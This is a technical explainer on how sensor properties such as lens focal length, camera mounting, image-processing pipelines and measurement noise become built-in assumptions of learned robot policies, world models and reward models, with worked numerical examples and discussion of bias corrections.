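# How Sensor Properties Become Hidden Assumptions in Learned Reward and World Models

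## What sensors report and what models learn from them

In robot learning, engineers train a robot's behaviour from recorded data instead of programming it by hand. They use sensor readings, such as camera images, joint angles and fingertip pressures, to train models that choose the next action, predict what will happen or score how well a task is going. Every reading depends on both the scene and properties of the sensor, such as its lens, its mounting, its noise and the wavelengths it responds to. A model can therefore absorb the sensor's properties along with the scene's, usually without anyone writing them down or testing for them. Few researchers have studied this directly. Most of the relevant evidence comes from work in robot learning, computer vision and system identification (fitting mathematical models to measured behaviour) that usually addressed other questions.

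In one example, a robot arm must put a red cup in a grey tray. One colour camera on a fixed stand points down at the table at an angle. Each arm joint has an angle sensor, and each gripper finger has a touch pad. An operator steers the arm through the task a few hundred times while a computer stores the images, joint angles, touch signals and commands. The log does not record the camera's height, tilt, exposure settings or internal software, although all of these shaped every image.

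### From the scene to the stored image

Light from a lamp bounces off the cup and enters the lens, which projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sensor. The image doesn't record distance, so a small cup close by and a larger one further off can produce the same outline. The lens also delivers less light to the edges of the image, as Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues explain in *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021), so a tray in the corner comes out darker than the same tray in the middle until software corrects it.

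A camera has a mosaic of tiny colour filters behind its lens, usually red, green and blue ones arranged in a Bayer pattern. Each pixel lies under one filter and records only that colour. The filters reduce the continuous spectrum of light to three broad bands, so two paints with different spectra can produce identical values. The exact shape of the bands depends on the sensor's make and model.

Under each filter a photodiode turns photons into electric charge. The European Machine Vision Association, EMVA (2021), describes the rest of the electronics in its standard 1288 for measuring camera performance. Some fraction of the photons, the quantum efficiency η(λ), frees electrons; this fraction varies with the wavelength λ. A capacitor converts the charge to a voltage, an amplifier raises the voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter rounds it to a whole number. In an ideal camera the chain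 is linear:

mean grey value = dark value + K × η(λ) × mean number of photons

Here K is the overall gain, and the dark value is the pixel's output with no light at all.

*Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists three sources of random noise in raw images: shot noise, because photons arrive irregularly; thermal noise in the pixels; and read noise from the readout circuit. Rounding adds a little more. Better electronics cannot remove shot noise, because it comes from the physics of light. If green light falls on a pixel 3 micrometres across, at 1 microwatt per square centimetre, for 10 milliseconds, EMVA's conversion formula gives about 2,500 photons, which a sensor with a quantum efficiency of 60 per cent turns into about 1,500 electrons. Such counts vary by roughly the square root of their mean, here 39 electrons or 2.6 per cent. In the shadow inside the tray,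 with a twentieth of the light, the count is 75 and varies by nearly 9, or more than 11 per cent, so the tray's interior is noisier relative to its brightness than the cup. In very bright areas the photodiode fills up, and a highlight on the cup then gives the same number as a reflection ten times stronger.

The values up to this point are called "raw". An image signal processor (ISP) turns them into an ordinary colour picture, in stages that engineers designed for human viewers. Delbracio and colleagues describe a typical sequence. The ISP subtracts the dark value, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and corrects the lens's shading with a map made at the factory. Demosaicing then interpolates the two missing colours at each pixel, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished image are estimates. White balance divides each colour channel by an estimate of the lamp's colour,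 and lookup tables adjust the hues to the manufacturer's preference. Tone mapping reduces each value from 10–14 bits to 8–10, which at the extreme means going from 16,384 levels to 256. Noise reduction smooths the image and can remove fine texture.

To set white balance, the camera commonly estimates the lamp's colour from the picture itself. When the gripper carries a large red cup into the frame, this estimate can shift, which changes the grey tray's pixel values even though the tray itself hasn't changed.

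The last step is compression, typically JPEG, which removes fine detail by rounding. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) also places chroma subsampling, which stores colour at lower resolution than brightness, in this step.

*Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) traces how this processing also changes the noise in an image. At the sensor, each pixel's noise is independent of its neighbours'. Demosaicing mixes neighbouring values, which correlates their noise and gives each colour channel a different noise level. JPEG compression then reduces the noise. EMVA does not allow its linear test to be used on cameras that demosaic, denoise or sharpen, because the test assumes that the noise in every pixel is independent.

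Many of these algorithms are trade secrets. Two manufacturers can use the same ISP hardware and tune it differently. Delbracio and colleagues report that some manufacturers sell the same camera with different colour settings in different regions, often more vivid in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. So a replacement camera can produce different images of a table that hasn't changed.

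### Sensors other than colour cameras

Depth cameras infer the distance that an ordinary camera doesn't record. A stereo camera measures how far a feature shifts between two images and computes distance from that shift and the spacing of the lenses. A time-of-flight camera measures how long the light it emits takes to return. Some depth data don't come from a depth sensor. *From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026), a tutorial for roboticists, describes the common practice of annotating ordinary video with depth estimates from another vision model.

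A joint encoder measures the angle of a shaft. Software calculates the gripper's position from all the joint angles and the assumed lengths of the arm's segments, so a 0.1-degree error in the shoulder encoder's zero point shifts the calculated position by 1.4 millimetres at a reach of 80 centimetres. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rate of turn. Software obtains orientation by adding up the rate of turn over time, so a constant error of 0.01 degrees per second grows to 6 degrees in ten minutes unless another reference corrects it. Touch sensors measure how a pad deforms or how its electrical properties change, and software infers contact and force from that.

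In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) use a mug as their running example and warn against reading too much into sensor signals. The intensity of a touch signal does not directly specify force, and a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. An image can show the mug's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with other objects uncertain. The sensors also run at different rates and with different delays, so the joint angles stored with an image may come from a slightly different moment.

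### Four properties and two kinds of error

*Noise* is variation in the readings of an unchanged scene, like the grain in a phone photo taken in a dim restaurant. *Calibration* is the known relation between the readings and the quantity they measure; a kitchen scale that shows 5 grams when empty is out of calibration. For a camera, calibration covers its position and orientation (the extrinsics) and its focal length, image centre and lens distortion (the intrinsics). *Resolution* is the smallest difference a sensor can register in space, time or value. A number plate that is legible in a photo taken from ten metres may be a few grey blocks in one taken from a hundred. *Spectral response* is the sensor's sensitivity to each wavelength. When someone presses a button on a television remote, its tip looks dark to the eye but glows on many phone screens, because those phones' sensors respond to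 near-infrared light.

These properties produce different kinds of error. JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012), the reference dictionary of measurement science, defines measurement error as the measured value minus a reference value, and divides it into random and systematic error. Random error varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and its mean is generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. Suppose that software locates the cup with a random error of 3 millimetres, and that an unnoticed camera tilt shifts the result another 5 millimetres to the left. Averaging over 100 images with independent errors reduces the random error to 0.3 millimetres, but the 5-millimetre error remains however many images are used. Someone who knows about the tilt can subtract its effect, but JCGM notes that a systematic error and its causes may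 be unknown.

Noise is usually random error and calibration error is usually systematic, but the classification depends on what counts as a repetition. For one robot, the camera's tilt is the same in every demonstration, so the error is systematic. If fifty technicians each mount a camera by hand on a different robot, the tilt varies across the robots, and the same fault behaves like random error. A model trained on data from the one robot has little evidence for separating the tilt from the layout of the table, whereas a model trained on data from all fifty has some.

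### Where readings enter training

In training, a sensor reading can be the model's input, the target the model must predict, or the evidence behind a label.

| Model | Takes in | Puts out | Part played by sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Images, an instruction, usually joint state | A run of future actions | Input |
| World model | Current observation and an action | Next observation or state | Input and, often, target |
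| World-action model (WAM) | Observation and an instruction | Future observations and actions | Input and target |
| Reward model | Usually images or video, and a task description | Usually a score | Input and, often, basis of the label |

A VLA is a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as π(Aₜ | oₜ), meaning that the model assigns probabilities to possible "chunks" Aₜ of upcoming actions given the observation oₜ at time t. The robot part of its training compares predicted actions with recorded ones, so pixels matter only insofar as they help reproduce the operator's movements. In the cup-and-tray example, the camera never moves and the cup always starts on the table, so the cup's position in the image is enough to determine where the arm must reach. The learned mapping from pixels to reach therefore depends on how the camera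 is mounted. Where the log records an action as the arm's next measured pose, the encoders also supply the training target.

Images from other cameras also shape a VLA. Its core is a vision-language model trained on pairs of images and text, mostly from the web. People take most digital photographs with phones, so many of those images had probably gone through an ISP tuned for human viewers. The camera above the table may not process its images the same way.

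World models predict what follows an action. In their tutorial, Zhang and colleagues write one step as yₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | oₜ, aₜ), where aₜ is the action and yₜ₊₁ is either the next observation or a "state", such as a compact internal code or a list of object positions. If the target is the next image, the training error can include differences that come from the camera alone. The tutorial lists sensor noise, background, illumination and texture among the irrelevant variations that such a model may have to account for. Predicting a state avoids some of this, but in many systems an encoder still computes the state from images.

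A WAM uses pixels both as input and as a prediction target. It learns p(future observations, Aₜ | oₜ, ℓₜ), where ℓₜ is the instruction. Most current WAMs start from a pretrained video-generation model. Kadam and Parsa report that one of them, DreamZero, has 14 billion parameters and learned to predict video and actions jointly from about 500 hours of real-robot data.

With reward models, the difficulty is in the labels. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, point out that an image does not directly show progress, which depends on the task and on what happened earlier. Developers therefore need a source of labels. Human annotators can score the recordings, a program can treat the later frames of a successful demonstration as closer to completion, or another AI model can judge the images. A simulator can also produce labels from its internal state,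 which includes the objects' true positions, so these labels do not depend on a camera. If the cup stands behind the tray but overlaps it in the image, an annotator who sees only the video may mark a failure as a success.

The model in *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), for example, receives a video of a whole attempt with its instruction and returns a progress score from 1 to 5. Existing robot recordings consist mostly of successes, so the researchers made failures out of them. They either kept the video and swapped the instruction, so that a video of a cup being put into a tray became a failed attempt at some other task, or cut the video short so that it showed only partial progress. This yielded 54,135 examples, and people verified the ones in the test set. The recordings come from many robots and several kinds of viewpoint, so the cameras vary. But neither operation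 changes the camera within an example, and the method does not itself create pairs in which two sensors record the same event and both recordings get the same score.

### When the instrument becomes part of the answer

*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy problem in which a learner has to find a hidden rectangle using a sensor that returns only "inside" or "outside". The learner takes readings on an even grid over a fixed square, then draws the smallest rectangle that contains every "inside" point and no "outside" point. Even with correct training, each edge may be off by up to one grid cell. With readings every 5 centimetres, the error can reach 5 centimetres, and halving the spacing halves that limit. A finer grid does not help if the true rectangle extends beyond the square. The learned rectangle then stops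 at the square's border because the sensor took no readings past it, and nothing in the learned shape distinguishes that edge from a real one.

The question for the arm is when a fact about its sensors becomes a belief about the world or about success. Here, "belief" means only a regularity that a model's predictions, actions or scores depend on. Suppose someone knocks the camera stand and the camera turns by one degree. Its view shifts by about 17 millimetres at a distance of one metre, while the cup and the tray stay where they were. If the policy learned a fixed rule for converting pixel positions into reaches, the gripper now closes beside the cup.

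## Why training turns sensor properties into assumptions

To see how training produces a rule that works for only one camera position, write a reading as

y = h(s, φ) + ε

Here s is the state of the world, such as the cup's position and width. The sensor parameters φ include focal length, mounting angle and colour filters. The observation function h combines s and φ into a reading, and ε is noise. Engineers who fit models to moving systems use almost the same equation. Jordana, Carpentier and Righetti (2021), in *Learning Dynamical Systems from Noisy Sensor Measurements using Multiple Shooting*, write y = g(x) + ε for a state x and train a neural network as g. Their equation has no φ, so the sensor's effects end up in the network's weights, mixed with everything else g has to capture.

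Suppose that a model must estimate s, here the cup's distance, from y, and that training minimises the squared error. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the best output is the average of s over all the training situations that could have produced that reading. The sensor parameters enter the average like this, with the sum running over the values of φ in the training data:

E[s | y] = Σ p(φ | y) × E[s | y, φ]

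E[s | y, φ] is the expected distance if the reading came from sensor setting φ, and p(φ | y) is the probability that it did. A setting that never occurred in training has probability zero. If training contained only one setting, φ₀, the sum reduces to E[s | y, φ₀]. The model then gives the right answers for φ₀ without representing φ₀, because it has no input or internal variable for the camera that could take another value.

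*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) works through a linear case of this averaging. A variable e describing the environment affects the outcome but is missing from the inputs. The best prediction replaces e with its expected value, and the remaining uncertainty about e widens the predicted spread. In the paper's formula, this widening disappears as the variation of e in the data goes to zero. By the same logic, the error bars of a model trained with one camera don't include the uncertainty from switching to another.

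A sensor assumption is a sensor property that a model relies on because of its loss function or training data. The loss function can include the assumption, the training data can hold the property constant, or the property can help the model predict the answer.

### One cup and two lenses

In a simple camera without distortion, with the focal length in pixels,

size in the image = focal length × true size / distance

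A cup 0.1 metres wide stands 0.6 metres from a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, so its image is 600 × 0.1 / 0.6 = 100 pixels wide. If every training image shows this cup through this camera, the model can learn the rule "distance = 60 / width in pixels". The 60 is the focal length times the cup's width, but nothing in the data separates the two factors. If a technician then fits a camera with a focal length of 900 pixels, the cup's image is 150 pixels wide at the same distance. The rule gives 60 / 150 = 0.4 metres, so a gripper that relies on it closes 20 centimetres short of the cup.

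The new image contains no sign that anything is wrong. Training images routinely showed a 150-pixel cup when the cup really was at 0.4 metres, so a check for unusual cup sizes would not flag the new one.

Noor and Arifin (2026), in *Zoom In, Scale Out*, measured this error in current models that estimate distance in metres from a single photo. They cropped each photo and enlarged the crop to full size, which reproduces the view through a longer lens from the same spot. The distances in the scene stay the same, so the estimates should too. Over 800 photos of streets, rooms and other scenes, zooming changed the estimates of the small version of the widely used Depth Anything V2 almost exactly as walking closer would. At a threefold zoom, they fell to about 0.35 of their original values. In the cup example, where the lens changed 1.5-fold, the same trend would turn an estimate of 0.6 metres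 into 0.41. An equal loss of detail without the zoom moved the estimates by only 1.3 per cent, so blur from the enlargement was not the cause.

A robot can make the same mistake when it reaches for an object. Xue, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Camera Choice*, trained a policy to pick up a cup using a single fisheye camera on the robot's wrist, then rescaled the images at test time. At the training scale, the policy scored 0.75 out of 1 over 20 trials. Enlarging the images made the cup look closer, so the gripper stopped too early and the score fell to zero. Shrinking them made the gripper reach too far, and the score fell to 0.5.

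### When different worlds give the same reading

A cup spans 150 pixels in the image both at 0.4 metres with a focal length of 600 pixels and at 0.6 metres with a focal length of 900 pixels. In general, two different pairs (s₁, φ₁) and (s₂, φ₂) can satisfy h(s₁, φ₁) = h(s₂, φ₂). Statisticians then call s and φ non-identifiable, because more readings of the same kind cannot separate them. *Metric3D*, a 2023 paper on a depth model, starts from this problem and points out that doubling both the focal length and the distance leaves an object's image the same size, so training on both cameras gives the network two different labels for one appearance.

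The ambiguity is nearly as bad for a whole scene. Noor and Arifin show that a zoomed photo is identical, pixel for pixel, to an unzoomed photo of the same scene squashed along the viewing direction. At a twofold zoom, a car 4.5 metres long looks the same as an unzoomed car 2.25 metres long at half the distance, with the same width and height. A model that has learned how long cars usually are, or that rooms have square corners, can detect that something is wrong. A flat wall facing the camera provides no such clue, because it stays flat when squashed.

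Resolving this ambiguity requires information from outside the image, such as the focal length or how far a wrist-mounted camera has moved. If the camera moves 0.1 metres towards the cup and the cup's image grows from 150 to 180 pixels, the starting distance was 0.1 × 180 / (180 − 150) = 0.6 metres, whatever the focal length. The 0.1 metres comes from the joint encoders, so the result depends on their calibration instead of the camera's.

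Non-identifiability also affects models of motion. Rudy, Kutz and Brunton (2018), in *Deep learning of dynamics and signal-noise decomposition with time-stepping constraints*, trained a network to learn how a system moves while estimating the measurement error at every time step. Their basic loss function has a perfect but useless solution, in which the system never moves and measurement error accounts for all the apparent motion. They added a penalty on large errors, which raises the loss for that solution. The penalty is reasonable, but it builds in an assumption that the sensor's errors are small, which the data alone could not have established.

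### Assumptions in the loss function

Rudy and colleagues chose their penalty openly. A more common assumption comes with the squared error itself. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the negative log-probability of a reading y under a prediction μ is

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + log σ + a constant

When σ is the same for every reading, only (y − μ)² affects which prediction is best. Minimising squared error is therefore the same as maximising likelihood under Gaussian noise of constant variance. Jordana and colleagues derive their loss function this way from an explicit noise model, and Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, gives the equivalence for world models that predict internal codes instead of pixels. *Halo* (2026), a forecasting paper, notes that using either squared or absolute error amounts to assuming some noise distribution, and that a network can drop the constant-variance assumption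 by predicting the variance along with the mean.

Raw camera readings violate the assumption because shot noise grows with the light. An error of 20 electrons is about half a standard deviation for the brightly lit pixel in the earlier example and more than two for the pixel in the tray's shadow, which gets a twentieth of the light. Squared error penalizes both equally. Dividing each squared error by the pixel's true variance would make the shadow pixel's error count 20 times as much as the bright pixel's. Few developers who choose squared error are likely to think of it as an assumption about their camera.

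Sometimes a loss function contains an assumption that its developers did not intend. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, from the published descriptions and code. The network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each predicted reading, and the paper on the model's follow-up version says that σ captures the noise. However, the code draws a random sample from this distribution and takes its squared error against the actual reading y. That error averages (y − μ)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero, so training pushes the predicted noise towards zero however noisy the sensor is. The released code never passes σ to the policy, which limits the harm.

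When training uses the wrong likelihood, the estimate still converges to a well-defined limit as data accumulate, but that limit may not equal the quantity of interest. Halbert White showed this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), the standard reference. Geyer's lecture notes, *5601 Notes* (2003), describe the limit as the best approximation to the truth within the assumed model, meaning the one with the highest expected log-likelihood under the true distribution.

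Suppose half the training images of the cup come from the 600-pixel camera and half from the 900-pixel camera, with the same range of distances for each, and the model allows only one focal length. Fitting the cup's size in the image by squared error gives a focal length of 750 pixels. When the model uses this value to estimate distance, it places a cup 0.6 metres away at 0.75 metres in images from the 600-pixel camera and at 0.5 metres in images from the 900-pixel camera. Adding a million more images from the same mix would leave the estimate at 750 pixels, with less statistical uncertainty.

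### Assumptions from what never varied

The error in that example comes from the model's single focal length. A more flexible model can infer the camera from clues in the image, but it learns to do so only if the training cameras differed. *FoundationGeo* (2026) tested this directly by rendering the same synthetic scenes along the same camera paths, once with a single focal length and once with many, and fine-tuning two depth models on each version. Training on many focal lengths gave consistently better results on datasets the models had not seen. Since the scenes were identical, the difference is due to the focal lengths.

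Noor and Arifin offer a simple account of how far such learning goes. Let the logarithms of the training cameras' focal lengths have mean μ and variance τ², and let each image provide a clue x to the true value, with error variance σ². The estimate with the lowest squared error is

μ + ρ(x − μ), where ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With one training camera, τ² and ρ are both zero, so the estimate is μ whatever the image shows, as in the cup example. As the cameras become more varied, ρ rises towards 1, but it reaches 1 only if the clue is perfect. Otherwise, the estimate is pulled back towards the training cameras. The measurements fit this account. When the zoom tripled the true focal length, three models' estimates of it grew by factors of only 1.63 to 2.05. One of these models, Depth Pro, calculates distance by multiplying its focal-length estimate by a separate network output. When Noor and Arifin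 replaced that estimate with the true focal length, the zoom error almost vanished.

Xue and colleagues instead varied the property artificially, by enlarging or shrinking each training image at random. The retrained policy scored 0.725 on the enlarged test images, where the original policy had scored zero. At the original scale, retraining raised the score from 0.75 to 1. The method also worked with a real change of lens. A larger policy, π0.5, trained with a 180-degree lens, scored 0.5 when tested with a 150-degree lens, and 0.95 after training with random scaling. They attribute the improvement to the policy now comparing the object with the gripper, whose fingers are also in view. If so, the gripper provides a reference of known size, which a camera on a distant stand might not have in view.

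### Assumptions that training rewards

A sensor property that varies can also do harm when it predicts the answer. The best-known case comes from *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015), which sought to train image networks without human labels. A network was given two neighbouring patches from a photo and trained to predict which of eight positions the second occupied relative to the first. The researchers expected this to require some knowledge of objects, such as that an ear belongs above a cheek. A line running from one patch into the next would give the position away without that knowledge, so they left a gap of about half a patch and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

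The network also used chromatic aberration as a cue. The researchers discovered this when they looked up which patches it treated as similar and found that some had nothing in common except their place in the photo. A lens bends different wavelengths by different amounts, and in some cameras the green channel is slightly shrunken towards the image centre. The offset between green and the other colours therefore indicates where on the lens a patch came from, and once both patches are located, their relative position is easy to work out.

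To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained a second network to predict a patch's absolute position. It did poorly overall, but on the best tenth of the images its error was 0.255, against 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green–magenta component of the colours raised the error to 0.321, so some location information probably survived. As an alternative fix, they replaced two of the three colour channels with noise. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later proposed blurring the colour information instead, and noted that aberration is an imperfect cue because it differs between lenses. The network still learned it from 1.3 million web photos, which must have come from many cameras. Variety among sensors did not remove a cue that many of them shared, and researchers have since found camera traces in modern image encoders too.

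A robot policy can use the camera's position as a cue for which task to perform. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0 on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera viewpoint and instruction. When they gave the robot the second instruction under the first viewpoint, it carried out the first task. The viewpoint had been enough to tell the tasks apart in training, so the policy could choose the right task without using the instruction.

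Xing and colleagues quantify the risk with normalised mutual information, which is 0 when task and viewpoint are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, it equals 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum, over both datasets, of the entropy (variety, in bits) of the tasks and of the viewpoints within each. One task and one viewpoint per dataset give C = 0 and a value of 1. Four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints per dataset give C = 8 and a value of one third. The formula assumes that tasks and viewpoints are independent within each dataset. When the researchers broke this condition in a simulated test, by increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but giving every task its own, success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

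More variety can thus remove an assumption that arises because a sensor property never changes, but strengthen one that arises because the property is correlated with something else. In the real-robot experiment, the researchers broke the correlation by adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, and success on the swapped combinations rose from 0.2 to 0.75.

### When the assumption is harmless

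When training builds a camera's properties into a model, learning may be working as it should. Every model needs assumptions, and a robot with one camera gains nothing from allowing for cameras it will never have. As long as the camera stays at φ₀, no other estimate has a lower expected squared error than E[s | y, φ₀]. In the cup example, the model fitted to one camera was exactly right for that camera, while the model fitted to both was wrong for each.

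Removing an assumption can also reduce accuracy. Noor and Arifin fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 to give the same distances at every zoom, and its average error on ordinary street photos rose from 13.8 to 17.5 per cent. Giving Depth Pro the true focal length eliminated its zoom error but increased its typical scale error on unzoomed photos by more than a third, apparently because the rest of the network had adapted to the model's own estimates of focal length.

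A model that is given φ still makes assumptions. As *What the Averages Hide* (2026) explains, the second version of Metric3D learns depth for one standard camera and multiplies the result by the real focal length divided by 1,000. Noor and Arifin found that it handled zoom well when they supplied the correct focal length. When they supplied the focal length from before the crop, as a photo's stored metadata might, it did about as badly as a model with no camera information. The model assumes that the recorded focal length is correct instead of assuming a fixed lens, which is an improvement if someone keeps the record up to date.

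Wrong assumptions about noise are often the least harmful. *Pseudo Maximum Likelihood Methods* (Monfort, Trognon and Gourieroux, 1984) shows when a wrong likelihood still recovers the mean in the long run. A Gaussian likelihood with constant variance does so, provided that the formula for the mean is right. So a model trained by squared error can still predict the average reading well when its assumptions about the camera's noise are wrong, though it will use its data less efficiently and its implied error bars will be wrong. This result doesn't cover a wrong focal length, which puts the error in h and therefore in the mean.

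h remains usable as long as the change in φ keeps its error within what the task tolerates. A 1 per cent change in focal length shifts the cup's estimated distance by about 6 millimetres at 0.6 metres, which a gripper with a centimetre of margin would absorb. The 50 per cent change in the example exceeds any such margin. Real policies may have little margin. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that the performance of current policies drops significantly when someone bumps the camera even slightly. An assumption that came from correlation can fail even when the sensor does not change. In the experiment by Xing and colleagues, both cameras stayed where they were, and the only change was an instruction that had never been paired with that view. Similarly, a reward model could give wrong scores while every sensor worked as before, if the camera angle had helped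 to predict success in its training data.

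## How measurement noise biases learned dynamics and features

Training by squared error can recover the right average reading even when the assumed kind of noise is wrong. But a world model trained this way learns the average next reading given the current reading, which is noisy too. The relation between two noisy readings differs from the relation between the underlying states, and more data does not remove the difference. Statisticians have known about this effect, called attenuation bias or regression dilution, since 1904.

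### Why noise makes motion look damped

Suppose that the robot's gripper sits on a springy wrist. After a push, the wrist settles slowly and keeps 95 per cent of its displacement from each time step to the next, while small random pushes w keep it moving:

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + wₜ, with a = 0.95

yₜ = xₜ + ηₜ

Here x is the displacement, y is the sensor's reading and η is noise, independent from one step to the next. An engineer who has only the readings fits a rule that predicts each one from the one before. The least-squares coefficient is the covariance of the two readings divided by the variance of the earlier one. Noise at different times is unrelated, so it drops out of the covariance, but it stays in the variance:

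fitted coefficient = Cov(yₜ₊₁, yₜ) / Var(yₜ) = a × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(η))

If the displacement has a standard deviation of 3 millimetres and the noise 1 millimetre, the shrinking factor is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9 and the fitted coefficient is 0.855. The model predicts further ahead by applying this coefficient repeatedly. After ten steps it predicts that 21 per cent of a displacement remains (0.855¹⁰), but 60 per cent actually does (0.95¹⁰). The modelled wrist settles about three times as fast as the real one, as if it had much more friction.

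The fit is still the best linear rule for predicting this sensor's next reading from its current one. A large reading is usually a somewhat smaller displacement plus some noise in the same direction, so the next reading is likely to be smaller. The fitted rule has a mean squared error of 2.69 square millimetres, while the true coefficient would give 2.78. The wrong coefficient would therefore score better in a one-step test on held-out data, and a monitor that detects faulty sensors by their large prediction errors would not flag this one.

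The problem starts at the second step, when the model's input becomes its own prediction. That prediction contains no fresh noise, but the coefficient shrinks it as if it did. Regressing the reading ten steps ahead directly on the current one would give a coefficient of 0.54, because the factor of 0.9 would apply only once. The one-step coefficient is also specific to the sensor. With a noiseless sensor, the best value would be 0.95, but the trained model would still use 0.855.

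*Sample Efficient Algorithms for Linear System Identification under Noisy Observations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same problem for systems with many state variables and with actions. It splits the least-squares error into a part that shrinks as the recording gets longer and a part that does not. The paper's set-up uses random actions, so the lasting bias affects only the coefficients on the state. In demonstrations, however, an operator who can see the scene chooses the actions. Each action then carries information about the true state that the noisy reading lacks, and the regression attributes some of the state's effect to the action.

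Noise in the target alone does not cause this bias. In *Active operator inference for learning low-dimensional dynamical-system models from noisy data*, Uy, Wang and colleagues (2021) start a simulated system from chosen states, so the inputs are exact and only the outcomes are noisy. Least squares is then unbiased, though its estimates scatter more as the noise grows. This is easy in a simulator, but a real robot can rarely start from an exactly known state.

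Neural networks trained on pairs of consecutive measurements have the same problem, as Jordana and colleagues point out, although the error in a nonlinear model is not always a simple shrinkage. They add that research on learning dynamics for robot control often ignores the bias or only filters the data first, which reduces the noise but leaves some bias.

### Corrections and what they must know about the noise

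Zhang, Zhang and colleagues adapt two classical corrections. The instrumental-variable method brings in an earlier reading, whose noise is unrelated to the noise in the current one:

Cov(yₜ₊₁, yₜ₋₁) / Cov(yₜ, yₜ₋₁) = a² Var(x) / (a Var(x)) = a

The engineer does not need to know how large the noise is, only that it is independent over time. The proof also requires the matrix corresponding to a to be invertible. The estimate then improves with more data at about the same rate as it would without noise. But if half of the noise carried over from each step to the next, the wrist's coefficient would be estimated as 0.93 instead of 0.95. Software that smooths readings before storing them can cause this.

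Bias compensation subtracts the noise variance from the denominator, which for the wrist gives 8.55 / (10 − 1) = 0.95. This requires knowing the actual variance, which an engineer could measure by clamping the wrist and recording the readings. Assuming a variance of 2 square millimetres instead of 1 would give 8.55 / 8 = 1.07. A coefficient above 1 means displacements grow without limit, so this overcorrected model would be worse than the uncorrected one.

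Jordana and colleagues search for a starting state and a transition rule whose simulated trajectory passes as close as possible to all the readings, so the noisy readings are never used as inputs. Long simulations tend to diverge during training, so the researchers cut each trajectory into pieces, typically of 10 to 100 steps, and penalise gaps between the end of one piece and the start of the next. This method, called multiple shooting, assumes that the noise is independent over time with constant variance and that the system moves without random pushes. The wrist would violate the last assumption. Their tests included pendulum images of 24 by 24 pixels with synthetic Gaussian noise.

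Where random pushes matter, a filter can estimate the state from the whole history of readings. The Kalman filter, the standard one for linear systems, moves its estimate part of the way towards each new reading, by a fraction calculated from the variances of the pushes and the sensor noise. For the wrist, the best fraction is 58 per cent, but it would be 35 per cent if the sensor's noise doubled to 2 millimetres. A world model with memory can learn such a filter from data without anyone specifying the noise. The learned filter is then tuned to the training sensor, so with a sensor that has different noise it follows the readings too closely or not closely enough.

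Training on predictions several steps ahead also reduces the bias. Minimising only the ten-step error would give the wrist a coefficient of 0.94. However, *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024) reports a large bias in a small simulated linear system when the one-step error had no weight. An intermediate weight made the estimate less variable than the one-step estimate, with comparable bias. Since the one-step estimate was unbiased in that system, the gain was in precision and did not come from correcting attenuation.

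### Noise that grows with the light

These formulas use one noise variance, but a camera's noise variance changes with brightness. The variance of shot noise equals the mean count, which in the earlier example was 1,500 electrons for the brightly lit pixel and 75 for the pixel in the tray's shadow. If the real brightness of both pixels varies with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the shrinking factor is 22,500 / (22,500 + 1,500) = 0.94 for the bright pixel and 56 / (56 + 75) = 0.43 for the shadowed one. A model that predicted each pixel from its own last value would learn that the same change fades much faster in the shadow than in the light. Subtracting the bright pixel's noise variance from the shadowed pixel's total variance would leave a negative number, so bias compensation needs a separate noise variance for each brightness.

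Image networks combine many pixels, which reduces the effect of noise. If 100 shadowed pixels changed together and their noise were independent, averaging them would raise the factor from 0.43 to 0.99. Demosaicing correlates the noise of neighbouring pixels, so the real gain would be smaller.

Squared error ignores these differences in variance, so when bright and dark pixels are equally common, about 95 per cent of the unavoidable error in raw values comes from the bright ones. Taking the square root of a photon count makes its variance nearly constant, and many cameras apply a tone curve close to a square root. Squared error may therefore suit an ordinary colour image better than a raw one, at least before noise reduction and compression change the noise again.

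### Changing noise and fixed noise

World models that work from images usually compress each image into a short list of numbers, often called a latent code. A reconstruction-based model trains its encoder by decoding the code back into an image and comparing the pixels with the original. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts the next image's code from the current code and usually the action, and has no decoder. If the encoder gave every image the same code, the predictions would be perfect, so developers add a loss term to keep the codes varied.

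A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder, so it gains nothing by encoding noise that it cannot predict. Sobal and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, using synthetic videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. They trained a linear layer to read the dot's position from the model's encoding. When the background changed in every frame, JEPA matched or beat reconstruction and needed no retuning as the noise grew. When the background stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos, JEPA failed, while reconstruction worked well with noise up to 1.5 times as bright as the dot.

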